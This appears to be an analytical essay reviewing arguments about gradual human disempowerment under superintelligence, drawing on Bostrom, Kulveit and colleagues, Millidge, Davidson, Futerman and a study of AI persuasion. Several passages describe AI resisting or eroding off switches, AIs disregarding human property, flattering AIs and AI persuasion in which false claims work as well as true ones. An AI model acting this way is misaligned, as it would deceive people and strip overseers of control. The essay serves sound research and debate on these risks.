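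It also matters to her that those in charge are human. They may care nothing about her, but they need air and food, and most of them have children, so they have a strong reason to keep the Earth habitable. She benefits from that without having to ask. AIs wouldn't automatically have the same reason. So even if Millidge's question has no good answer when it is about interest rates, it has one when it is about whether humanity persists.

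*Human Empowerment in an AI Society* also describes people losing influence today, but treats this as a failure that we should try to understand. Its examples include authoritarian regimes, which disempower almost everyone, and arms races that no country wanted. A harm can matter even if it is common and people live well despite it. For most of history parents could expect to bury a child, and many must still have found their lives worth living, but nobody concludes that those deaths didn't matter. Still, Millidge has good evidence for the more limited claim that many of the billions of people with almost no influence over the course of civilisation live well.

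### What the aristocracy lost

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks a peaceful loss of human power might even be good. He argued this in January 2025 in the comments on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which warns that AI could displace people from the economy, the state and culture without seizing power. Barnett points out that economic growth has often reduced some group's relative power, as the Industrial Revolution did to the aristocracy. He gives two reasons why few people regret the aristocracy's decline. The economy grew, so individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse as their class lost power. Most other people also gained, and their lives mattered too.

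Barnett thinks both reasons could apply to AI. People could live comfortably off their property, as retirees do, by trading land or investments to AIs for what they needed. AIs might also be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. Most of us think it's good that children grow up and pursue their own goals, and he would extend this view to AIs that act peacefully and lawfully. He considers the line between biological and silicon minds arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He finds it much more plausible to draw the line between minds that can feel and minds that can't.

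Another commenter, Ian Turner, asks whether AIs wouldn't end up owning all the capital if they were better at investing it. Barnett could partly accept this, as an example shows. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, AIs start with 1% and earn 10%, and both reinvest all their earnings.

| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
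| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 99 | Just under 50% | About 125 times |
| 200 | Less than 1% | About 17,000 times |

In this example, humans lose almost all their relative power and become enormously rich. But it assumes that AIs keep respecting human property when humans own less than 1% of everything.

Barnett relies on the law for this, arguing that any one person is very weak compared with everyone else combined, yet most people don't live in fear of their neighbours because society coordinates to protect each of them. Turner asks whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. His doubt seems justified, because people are similar enough that anyone who lets a mob rob her neighbour has reason to fear that she will be next. A rule that allowed AIs to rob only humans would give an AI much less to worry about. But Millidge suggests that AIs might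 keep existing property rights because those rights would help them deal with one another, and that human holdings might become too small to be worth a joint effort to seize.

Millidge's earlier essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, says that the aristocracy's decline took only 100 to 200 years and was violent in many countries. One commenter there lists the French royals and the Qing dynasty among the losers, and says that people notice "the royals who made it". Another cites estimates that eighteenth-century Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people, or about 2%, and doubts that anything like that proportion now lives off land. Others reply that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Nobody in the discussion gives figures for what happened to a typical noble family, though one commenter asks for them.

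Aristocrats who kept their houses were succeeded in power by other humans. They could marry into industrial families, and factory owners also wanted courts that protected property because they had property of their own. Aristocrats lost their superiority, but their grandchildren had the same vote as other citizens. Humans under a superintelligence might lose their equality as well, which would make them more like peasants before they could vote.

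A longer version of the argument, in the comments on the capital essay, partly answers this with the idea that people could join the winners, as some aristocrats did by becoming industrialists. People might upload their minds to computers and live among the AIs. They might also come to care about AIs, as the aristocrats came to care about others. One reply calls this "advance capitulation" and asks whether the argument's author would like to hand over all his possessions. Another asks whether AIs would care about humans in return.

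Barnett's second reason depends on whether AIs can feel. If they can, their flourishing might make up for a loss of human power, much as the peasants' gains made up for the aristocrats' losses. If they can't, perhaps nobody gains. Even if he is right that the world as a whole would be better, people would still need to find something to do with their lives.

### A world that doesn't need human effort

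Millidge's typical worker has a job and a family that needs her, but Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "solved world" in which human effort isn't needed for any practical purpose. Bostrom assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, so he doesn't discuss how they would live if they had lost control. But a machine that does everything better than people makes their effort unnecessary whoever is in charge, so most of his answers apply in both cases.

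Bostrom distinguishes two problems, which Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024) explains. One of them, shallow redundancy, is that machines do nearly all the paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope by developing a leisure culture that teaches them to enjoy things like art, sport, nature, food and conversation, and he gives historical precedents. Agatonović (2025) is more worried, because people have traditionally realised themselves through work.

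People have had less practice at living without work than they might have. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that growing wealth would nearly eliminate the need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less. They spent most of the gains on consumption, often to outdo one another. This kind of demand never ends, because two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht. But it won't create jobs for people if AI builds yachts better and more cheaply.

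A few jobs might remain because customers want a human to do them. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians. Voters might insist on a human president even if an AI made all the decisions, but she would have no more power than a constitutional monarch.

Deep redundancy extends to what people do outside work. Tiny robots could condition your muscles while you slept, so you wouldn't need to exercise. An AI could edit your brain so that you knew Japanese, so you wouldn't need to study. A robot might be better than you at changing, teaching and comforting your baby. Your friends might prefer to take their troubles to an AI. Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. He wonders whether people without such necessities would turn into "contented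 pleasure blobs".

Some of this would take a long time to arrive. To teach you a language directly, a machine would have to read perhaps trillions of connections in your brain, work out what they stored, and change them without damaging anything else. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could do it, so until then people would still have to read and practise. Even afterwards, they might choose to leave some questions unanswered so that they had something to discover later, which he compares to saving a rare bottle of champagne.

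### What would still be worth having

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He says pleasure might be the most important thing of all. He then adds the content of experience, such as contemplating beauty or understanding a difficult truth. Better minds could enjoy both far more than people can now.

People could also invent purposes. A golfer doesn't need the ball to be in the hole. She adopts that goal together with a rule that she must use clubs rather than carry the ball there, and the rule gives her something to do. An article on the book in The Independent gives the example of climbing Mount Everest. In a solved world, the rules of a game would have to exclude help from AI as well.

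Other purposes would be less arbitrary because they come from other people. If your friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding yourself, an AI can't do it for you, however good its speech. Traditions can work the same way, since a community that sent robots to perform its rituals wouldn't really be keeping them up. Bostrom thinks relationships are among the purposes most likely to last. A robot might make a better father, but a child whose father was replaced by one would still lose him, even if the robot looked exactly the same and nobody noticed the switch.

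Finally, he thinks people would notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape, which more urgent concerns now obscure.

Bostrom doesn't sort these sources of value by how much influence over civilisation they require, but most seem to need very little.

| Source of value | What people would need to decide | What an AI could do to spoil it |
|---|---|---|
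| Pleasure | Nothing | Stop providing it |
| Rich experience | Perhaps what to pay attention to | Choose everything they see |
| Invented purposes | Personal matters: their goals and rules | Help when nobody wants help |
| Purposes from other people | Personal matters, and local ones for shared traditions | Offer substitutes that everyone prefers |
| Quiet values | Mostly personal and local matters | Preserve the form of a tradition without its point |

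The AI's power to spoil things matters even for pleasure, because people could enjoy themselves without any influence but couldn't make sure the enjoyment continued. Invented purposes also depend on the AI not deciding the results. If an AI secretly adjusted the wind so that every golfer finished with the score that suited her best, her skill would make no difference to the result, just as in Yudkowsky's story of the AI that tops up everyone's earnings to a million dollars.

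Some traditions also require civilisational influence. Self-government is one, and in some countries people have died for it. By Bostrom's reasoning about rituals, people wouldn't be keeping up that tradition if they held elections whose results changed nothing, even though they could still meet, argue and count the votes, and some might enjoy it.

### Whether appreciating the good is enough

These things could make life pleasant and absorbing without making it meaningful. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If an AI could always produce more value without you, your life would fall short by that standard. Bostrom replies that you could still be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and asks why that shouldn't be enough. He adds that a solved world would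 give you better opportunities to do this than our world does.

Bostrom also proposes his own theory, on which a life can have meaning through an all-embracing purpose beyond itself, even if it produces nothing. Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. Hammerton objects that no one can tell whether they would until Bostrom explains how to weigh such different goods against each other.

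A reader might also doubt that a lack of purpose is much of a problem. In the blog review *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. The reviewer thinks Bostrom is mostly asking about people like himself, academics in rich Western societies. Someone who lived for millions of years would probably come to feel differently about purpose anyway.

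That may well be true, but the argument has limits. Bostrom expects human nature to become fully malleable in a solved world, so people who missed having a purpose could have the feeling removed. They could presumably do the same with a wish for a say in humanity's future. One commenter on the capital essay points out that if we may change our values to suit whoever is in charge, we could be happy with anything. Learning over many years to care less about purpose is different from having an AI remove the wish for it in an afternoon, at least if we care how people arrive at their values.

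### A life that somebody else runs

Bostrom's golfers and parents still run their own lives, but Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, considers people who don't. He imagines an AI far more intelligent than humans that always acts in their best interests. People first let it choose their dinner, and eventually their jobs and partners, because its choices turn out better than theirs. They could still decide for themselves, but their lives would be worse.

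Krook thinks nothing could compensate people for surrendering their autonomy, by which he means a person's ability to direct her own life, from her own motives and without outside control. If she surrendered it, he argues, she could no longer determine which goals to pursue, and her life "would lose any coherent subjective meaning".

Krook compares such people to someone under a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's decisions to a guardian who is supposed to act in that person's interests. The singer Britney Spears was under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, her work, her daily schedule and whether she could marry or have children, although she was well enough to tour the world. She eventually told the court, "I just want my life back." Krook thinks her case shows how people would feel if an AI made all their decisions, however good the results.

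Spears was unhappy partly because she disagreed with the arrangement and could see that other adults didn't live under one. Krook also has to address people who don't object. He discusses slave owners who claimed their slaves were happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This is a good reason to distrust a master's report of his slaves' feelings, and perhaps an AI's report on its subjects. But it doesn't show that nobody could be happy without autonomy. Krook assumes that no reward could make up for losing it, so anyone who doubts this will need another argument.

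A monk who has taken a vow of obedience lets his abbot decide where he lives and what work he does, yet he may find that his life makes more sense than before. He chose the vow, and he can probably leave. Krook himself connects autonomy with acting on desires that you want to have, and the monk wants to be someone who obeys. If the monk's life is coherent, coherence may depend less on who makes each decision than on whether the person has accepted the arrangement and can leave it. People who drifted into obeying an AI because it kept being right might neither have accepted the arrangement nor be able to leave it.

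Krook's examples are also mostly about personal decisions. If an AI forbade humanity to settle other stars but let everyone choose a career and a spouse, people would keep almost everything that Spears lost. They would also keep it under a ruler who left them what Luck calls optimal freedom. So Krook's argument doesn't show that a meaningful life requires influence over civilisation, even if he is right that it requires control over one's own affairs.

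Krook's point about self-driving cars seems to weaken this distinction. He cites research that found Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage than human drivers and 92% fewer for injuries. Some people already argue that humans should stop driving. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because it's raining hard. The reason for letting the AI decide who drives also seems to be a reason for letting it decide whether you go out. Anyone who accepts an AI's rule over humanity because it makes better decisions needs to explain why that reason wouldn't apply to their own life.

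### Whether a good ruler would keep control

The economist Jakub Growiec argued in January 2026 that a good future under a superintelligence's control would require the AI to pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, as Yudkowsky proposed. The AI would also have to keep improving its understanding of that volition, adapt it to new technology, and never favour its own control at people's expense. Growiec says nobody knows how to bring this about.

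He also doubts that people could want such a future. He thinks humans generally try to maximise control over their surroundings. They try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new ways of doing all three. So he concludes that humanity's extrapolated volition would always include keeping control over its own future. He admits he can't prove it, but his intuition is that even a bloodless and apparently happy loss of control could be dystopian.

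If Growiec is right about what people want, his two claims are hard to reconcile. An AI that did what humanity wanted would have to give control back, or at least let people take it back when they chose, so people living under it would have a say. A good future without a say would be possible only if Growiec were wrong about how much humanity wants control.

He may be wrong about that. He describes the four aims as instrumental, meaning that people pursue them for the sake of other things. People save money partly because they might fall ill, and they would save less if they knew someone would always look after them. If people want control mainly to be safe and healthy, and an AI made them safe and healthy for good, they might not miss control much. Millidge's view that almost nobody wants to control the galaxy also conflicts with Growiec's claim that humanity would like to command as much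 of the universe's matter and energy as possible. They could both be right about present-day people, since a person might have no such ambition herself and still want humanity to have plenty of room. Neither offers direct evidence of what people would choose.

Growiec's account also gives Millidge some support. He argues that hierarchies and failures to cooperate weaken the effect of people's wishes on where civilisation goes. Most individuals are cautious, but humanity tries out every new technology, however dangerous. Surveys find widespread fear of AI, yet companies keep developing it. On this account, even humanity as a whole has less of a say today than the phrase "human control" suggests. But Growiec draws the opposite lesson from Millidge, that people should try to steer better while they still can.

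### Projects and contributions

Some of this disagreement is about what people mean by a meaningful life. A woman who learns the cello or brings up a son gets meaning from her own projects, which could be worthwhile even if they made no difference to the wider world. If she spends thirty years developing a malaria vaccine or campaigning for women's right to vote, much of the meaning comes from changing other people's lives, perhaps for centuries.

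A person's own projects need time, some freedom in personal matters, and often other people. They may also need humanity to have a future. A composer might lose motivation if she knew nobody would be alive to hear her music in a hundred years, and a grandmother might care whether her family continued. But neither needs to secure that future herself. If an AI reliably kept humanity going, there would still be people to hear the composer's music.

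Contributing to humanity's course is more vulnerable, because an AI might do the useful work better or make the important decisions itself. If AI did all the research but people chose what humanity should become, the campaigner could still contribute, but the vaccine researcher couldn't. If the AI also made those choices, the campaigner's work would matter only if the AI changed its decisions in response to what people wanted. She would have that influence only because the AI allowed it, but if her campaign changed the outcome, she would still have made a real contribution.

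Even Millidge's typical worker could lose something of this kind, because contributions don't have to be historic. Bostrom notes that many people take pride in supporting a family or doing something useful for society, and a nurse can feel this pride without thinking she has changed the course of civilisation. The loss might be real but bearable for most people, since they also have friends, families and hobbies. It would be much worse for the few who have built their lives around changing the world.

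People can also care about humanity's control of its future without exercising any themselves. A football supporter who has no say in how her club is run may still be upset if it closes. Similarly, a woman who has never voted might be glad to belong to a species that governs itself, and might mind if that ended, even if nothing else in her daily life changed.

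## Whether power left to humans would last

Suppose humanity still governs itself when superintelligence arrives. People own almost everything, elections decide who governs, courts enforce the law, and AIs follow their owners' instructions. According to the argument from dependence, a superintelligence could end this arrangement whenever it liked. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could also lose their influence without any AI trying to take it. The paper is about incremental progress in AI, but its argument requires only that machines do nearly everything better than people, so superintelligence would strengthen it. Even if most individuals would lose little, as Millidge believes, humanity would no longer decide the existential questions.

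### Why institutions look after people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have simply because institutions need them matters more. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and you have the money because somebody wants your work. None of them has to care about you. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

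States need people too. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order or stand aside while a crowd storms the palace. It is hard to tell how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has ever lived without it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, largely agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks ordinary people have little effective say even now, and that governments serve them badly. But governments have to keep people alive and working, and worry about a revolt.

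### What happens when the need ends

A firm whose managers check every decision may lose to a rival whose AIs hire and invest without waiting for approval. Firms can copy an AI using only computing power, without the years it takes to train an engineer. People may also stop learning trades that they expect AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace. As wages disappear, most people lose their power as consumers unless they have property or somebody redistributes income.

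Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may get richer while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the absolute case, AIs outbid people for land and energy, or suppliers stop making goods that too few customers can afford. Food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

The state would collect taxes from AI companies rather than workers. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, and AIs could draft laws too complex for people to follow. Elections might continue while ministers signed whatever their AI advisers wrote.

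Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after people. It overstates the case by saying that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those states spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say, which fits Kulveit's argument better.

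Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes workers. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a blog, No Set Gauge, which treats a richer, more unequal and unusually static Norway as the best case. In that scenario, everyone would live well, but people without much capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world.

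Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so a creed that told its followers to stop eating would soon die out. Once AIs write, recommend and consume much of our culture, an idea could spread among them even if it ruined people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, where they became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

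Human culture might flourish and still matter less. Many Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors had, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### How one loss could speed up the others

A failing institution can weaken the healthy ones that might otherwise repair it. Governments can regulate companies, and public opinion can restrain governments, but companies can also influence both. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape the law and public attitudes. If the economy no longer served people, companies could likewise spend money promoting laws and ideas that made it easier to replace people.

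Fixing a loss of human power in one area can also cause a loss in another. If AI takes people's jobs and the government pays them an income, they come to rely on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government protects them from harmful AI content, it gains more control over what they hear. Giving voters more direct power would help only if AI-made culture hadn't already changed what they wanted.

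*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture priority because people get from it the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, which shows that software can change public life but not that the change is irreversible. The process might also begin before AIs work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that teams of people and AI assistants could outcompete unaided people even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values.

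Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start out fairly healthy. In his example, people with money would buy culture that suited them and defend their political power. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the systems could make one another better or worse. He worried most that people would come to believe in giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible.

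The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit's account includes only feedback that makes things worse, and leaves out protest, organised resistance and sudden changes of public mood. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could alone cause major conflict. That seems likely, but people resist most effectively while they can still stop work or win elections that matter. His objection is therefore a better reason to expect an early struggle than to expect people to regain their influence if they lose that struggle.

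### A century of compound growth

In the earlier example of humans and AIs investing side by side, humans started with 99% of all wealth. Suppose instead that they start with 90 units of capital, which grow 5% a year, and AIs start with 10 units, which grow 10% a year. After 100 years:

- humans have 90 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 11,800 units;
- AIs have 10 × 1.10¹⁰⁰, or about 137,800 units.

Humans are then about 130 times richer than at the start, but hold only about 8% of all capital. The table shows how much this depends on the AIs' growth rate.

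| AIs' growth rate | Human share after 100 years | Years until humans hold half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | Never |
| 6% | 78% | 232 |
| 7% | 58% | 116 |
| 10% | 8% | 47 |

Owning more at the start only delays the result. When humans started with 99%, their share fell to half after about 99 years instead of 47. The result would be the same even if AIs weren't better investors, for example if both sides earned 10% but people spent half their returns and AIs reinvested everything.

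The calculation assumes that AIs can own property and keep what they earn, that both growth rates hold for a century, that nobody taxes AIs, and that the law still protects human property when humans hold only 8%. Taxation alone could change the result. If governments took half of the AIs' 10% return, the AIs' wealth would grow at 5% and humans would keep their 90% share, even before governments handed out the money.

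A share of capital is also an imperfect measure of influence. People with 8% of it could direct only about 8% of investment, so they couldn't steer the economy by spending alone. But they might still constrain it through law, as a town council can forbid a factory even when the company behind it is far richer than the town. And people who own 90% of capital may decide very little if they don't understand what their managers are doing.

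### Whether ownership and law would protect people

Davidson thinks human property would probably last, at least if AIs do what people want. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to people, because they would own the capital. If AIs did earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If their pay stayed higher, governments could tax AI income at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't require AIs to own anything. You could let an AI run your investments without checking on it and still own the proceeds.

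In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge doubts that power left to humans would last. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, soon became more valuable than land. People who own today's companies might likewise miss out on whatever becomes valuable next. Buying a share of everything wouldn't necessarily help, because much of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders can't easily invest in.

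Millidge also argues that owners can't capture all the value their capital creates. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge nearly all of it as rent. He couldn't tell what a factory on the same land would earn, so the factory owner kept most of the gain. If AIs kept even 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share would fall below half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents usually keep less than half of new value. Even if they kept half, their share would fall below 1% after seven rounds, and fast growth would make the rounds shorter.

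Davidson answers that AIs could find good investments for people, much as venture capitalists do now. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy into OpenAI or Anthropic, however good the advice they got. Another commenter noted that such rules would also shut out most AIs, and so would mainly help well-connected humans. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, from the economist Philip Trammell's newsletter, predicts that inequality among humans will become extreme under full automation unless governments tax capital steeply and worldwide. Such inequality would leave nearly everyone powerless, though by Bales's definition humanity would keep its influence as long as a few humans steered events.

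Millidge's last reason applies even to those few. Shareholders already struggle to control managers, who know more about the business and spend all their time on it. AI managers would be faster and smarter, and would run companies their owners might not understand. He thinks people could therefore lose practical control well before they lost most of their property.

Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Davidson, noting that Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King no longer has much say over how much it collects or where the money goes. A commenter objected that Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, so the decline of kings looks more like a violent takeover than a quiet loss of influence. Both happened, since later monarchs gave up powers peacefully after seeing those executions.

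Lawmakers could forbid AIs to own anything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that human-owned companies, called A-corps, should hold the assets that AI agents use. The paper considers the worry that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, and replies that the profits from automation have to go somewhere. With A-corps, the AIs' 10% in the sum would belong to people, but the owners would still face Millidge's problem of controlling the manager.

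The law might also change. In a discussion of Kulveit's paper, a co-author responded to a critic's list of assumptions under which human influence might survive. He expected the one about AI rights to matter most and to fail first. People would also depend more on the state to protect their property. A woman who loses her savings today can live on her wages, but if nobody would hire her, losing her savings might leave her with nothing.

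### Whether obedient AIs would protect their owners

Mowshowitz thinks people could lose control even if every AI served its owner faithfully. He calls getting AIs to do that winning "Phase 1". In "Phase 2", people have to keep control of a world in which AIs outperform them at everything, and he knows of no good plan for doing so.

People could stop making decisions even if no AI disobeyed them or plotted with another AI. For example, two shipping companies might each have a perfectly obedient superintelligence. One board insists on approving every contract. The other lets its AI sign contracts on its own, and takes the first company's customers because it acts faster. The first board then lets its AI do the same, and people in both companies have stopped making the decisions. Mowshowitz expects this to happen in governments and private life too. He also expects many people to set AIs free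 deliberately, so that some AIs have no owner.

The economist Tyler Cowen, to whom Mowshowitz was replying, thinks checks and balances are more likely to last. Like Barnett, he notes that societies rarely turn on lone individuals, and he adds that American and Chinese AIs seem unlikely to conspire together. Mowshowitz answers that his scenario doesn't require a conspiracy. He argues that checks and balances among AIs wouldn't protect humans, just as those among humans don't protect monkeys, and that people would have to cooperate to resist the pressure to hand over decisions.

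Davidson questions whether handing over decisions is a loss, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that really served them might give them more effective control over events. In the shipping example, the owners keep their influence if they can still tell the AI to stop carrying coal, even if that costs them money. But even an obedient AI doesn't preserve their influence if the company would go bankrupt without carrying coal, or if they no longer understand what it carries.

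It also matters whom a government's AIs obey. Kulveit says that if they served the state as an institution, officials might end up rubber-stamping the AIs' decisions. If they served the president personally, he would become a dictator. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AIs' goals. They might, but they would have to agree on whose orders the AIs should follow instead.

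Davidson's strongest point is that only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that they would have honest superintelligent advisers and a strong interest in not losing power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks people could respond to a gradual problem as it emerged.

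But leaders already ignore good advice. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and then leave everything to an AI. Others would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Davidson himself describes how companies might sell flattering AIs because customers dislike honest ones, until hardly anyone hears the warnings. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

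### An off switch that people can't afford to use

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (Gideon Futerman, 2025) describes eight ways people could permanently lose their influence even if someone had solved the technical problem of building AIs that switch off when told to and never resist.

The simplest reason power left to humans might not last is that stopping the AIs would do too much harm, as in Minsky's example of a computer that runs an economy. Futerman adds that companies that profit from the AIs would lobby against building alternatives, so stopping the AIs might never become less harmful.

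A company that sometimes shuts down its AIs may also lose to a competitor that never does. Each owner would like the others to shut theirs down first and leave it the market, so perhaps nobody will. Futerman calls this situation permanent only if people lose the ability to agree to stop together before they have used it.

People could also give up the switch. Some might think it wrong to shut down a being with interests of its own, and legislators might give AIs a right not to be shut down. A company's board members might fear that hackers or fellow members would use the switch at the wrong moment. Even AIs indifferent to being shut down could become harder to stop over time. If some happened to pursue their goals in ways that interfered with the switch, those AIs would run longer and have more successors.

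A commenter, David Manheim, objects that a majority of citizens can't reliably get a data centre closed even today, so it is unclear what control people would be losing. But people do have leverage today that would weaken after superintelligence. Voters can elect a government that changes the law, and the data centre's owner still needs human staff, suppliers and customers.

### Ending the competition

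If competition forces people to give up control, one superintelligence that outgrew its rivals could remove that pressure. A commenter on Futerman's post hopes that a winning AI would hand some decisions back to people. It could do so because no rival would be able to take advantage if this slowed it down. But people would then have only as much influence as the winner's goals led it to grant them. Futerman's off switch would make that influence more secure only if someone could still use it against the winner.

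Several AIs could instead agree to limit how much they competed. They might enforce a tax on AI income everywhere, so that no country gained by dropping it. Davidson argues that this could be difficult even if the AIs want to cooperate, because one country's AI can't trust another country's AI without inspecting its code and training data, and each country might refuse to let a foreign AI it doesn't trust do that. People would also need AIs to represent them in the negotiations, since an agreement could end the competition and still divide everything among the AIs.

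In another comment on Futerman's post, Nesov asks which civilisation humans need to control. Humans might run their own society, with plenty of resources, inside a much larger civilisation of AIs. That would protect their local decisions and some civilisational ones, if outside AIs couldn't buy up the resources or outcompete the people in that society.

### When human influence would hold

Governments could put some of the necessary protections in place. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI income, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the more reason companies have to evade it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind.

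| What matters | Influence holds if | Influence erodes if |
|---|---|---|
| What AIs earn | People own it or tax it heavily | AIs keep it and reinvest it |
| Managing property | Owners can understand and redirect their AIs | Owners approve what they can't follow |
| Competition | Every serious rival accepts the same limits | Anyone who keeps humans involved loses |
| Stopping an AI | People could manage without it | They would go hungry without it |
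| Force | No government can use AI to ignore its citizens | AI police and soldiers make consent unnecessary |

Millidge would go further and let only humans have independent, long-term goals, with AIs carrying out limited tasks on human instructions. He thinks this is feasible because companies gain little from AIs that act entirely on their own. Mowshowitz expects such AIs to win, so keeping Millidge's limit would mean giving up a lot. Millidge doesn't expect the limit to last forever either, but he hopes it will give people time to merge with AIs and so compete as equals.

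Elections and title deeds would be poor evidence that the protections were working because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, formal authority could persist after people had lost effective influence. Better evidence would be a decision people made that left their country's AIs less profitable and was still in force years later. For example, people might decide to keep a forest that the AIs wanted for a power station, and the forest might still be there after ten years.

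People left with power would still need some way to defend it. Institutions have had to listen to people partly because they couldn't run without them, but a superintelligent economy could. Taxes, property rights and off switches would secure human influence only while somebody who wanted to keep them could enforce them against the strongest AIs. If only the AIs could enforce them, people might keep all of these protections for centuries, but their influence would depend on the AIs choosing to uphold them.

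## Whether people's judgement would stay their own

Suppose the strongest AIs uphold all these protections, and humanity holds a referendum on whether to leave Earth. The AIs will carry out whatever people choose, but most people talk it over with an AI before they vote. The AI might argue them into the answer it prefers. They might ask it how to vote, because it has usually been right before. Or they might have relied on it for so long that they can no longer think the question through without it. In any of these cases, the AI would have formed much of a decision that people had the right to make.

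Deliberate persuasion requires a human or AI who wants a particular answer, but people can habitually defer to an adviser that has no preference. They can also lose a skill through disuse, even if all the advice they get is excellent. Their values could shift because AI changes the culture around them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, but an adviser could affect one person's judgement even if the culture stayed the same.

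### Deliberate persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of AI against skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI moved it.

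| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had good conditions. They chose the policies that everyone argued about and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found no good evidence that any individual in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI.

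In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Whether participants thought they had been lied to had almost no relation to how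 often the persuader's claims were wrong.

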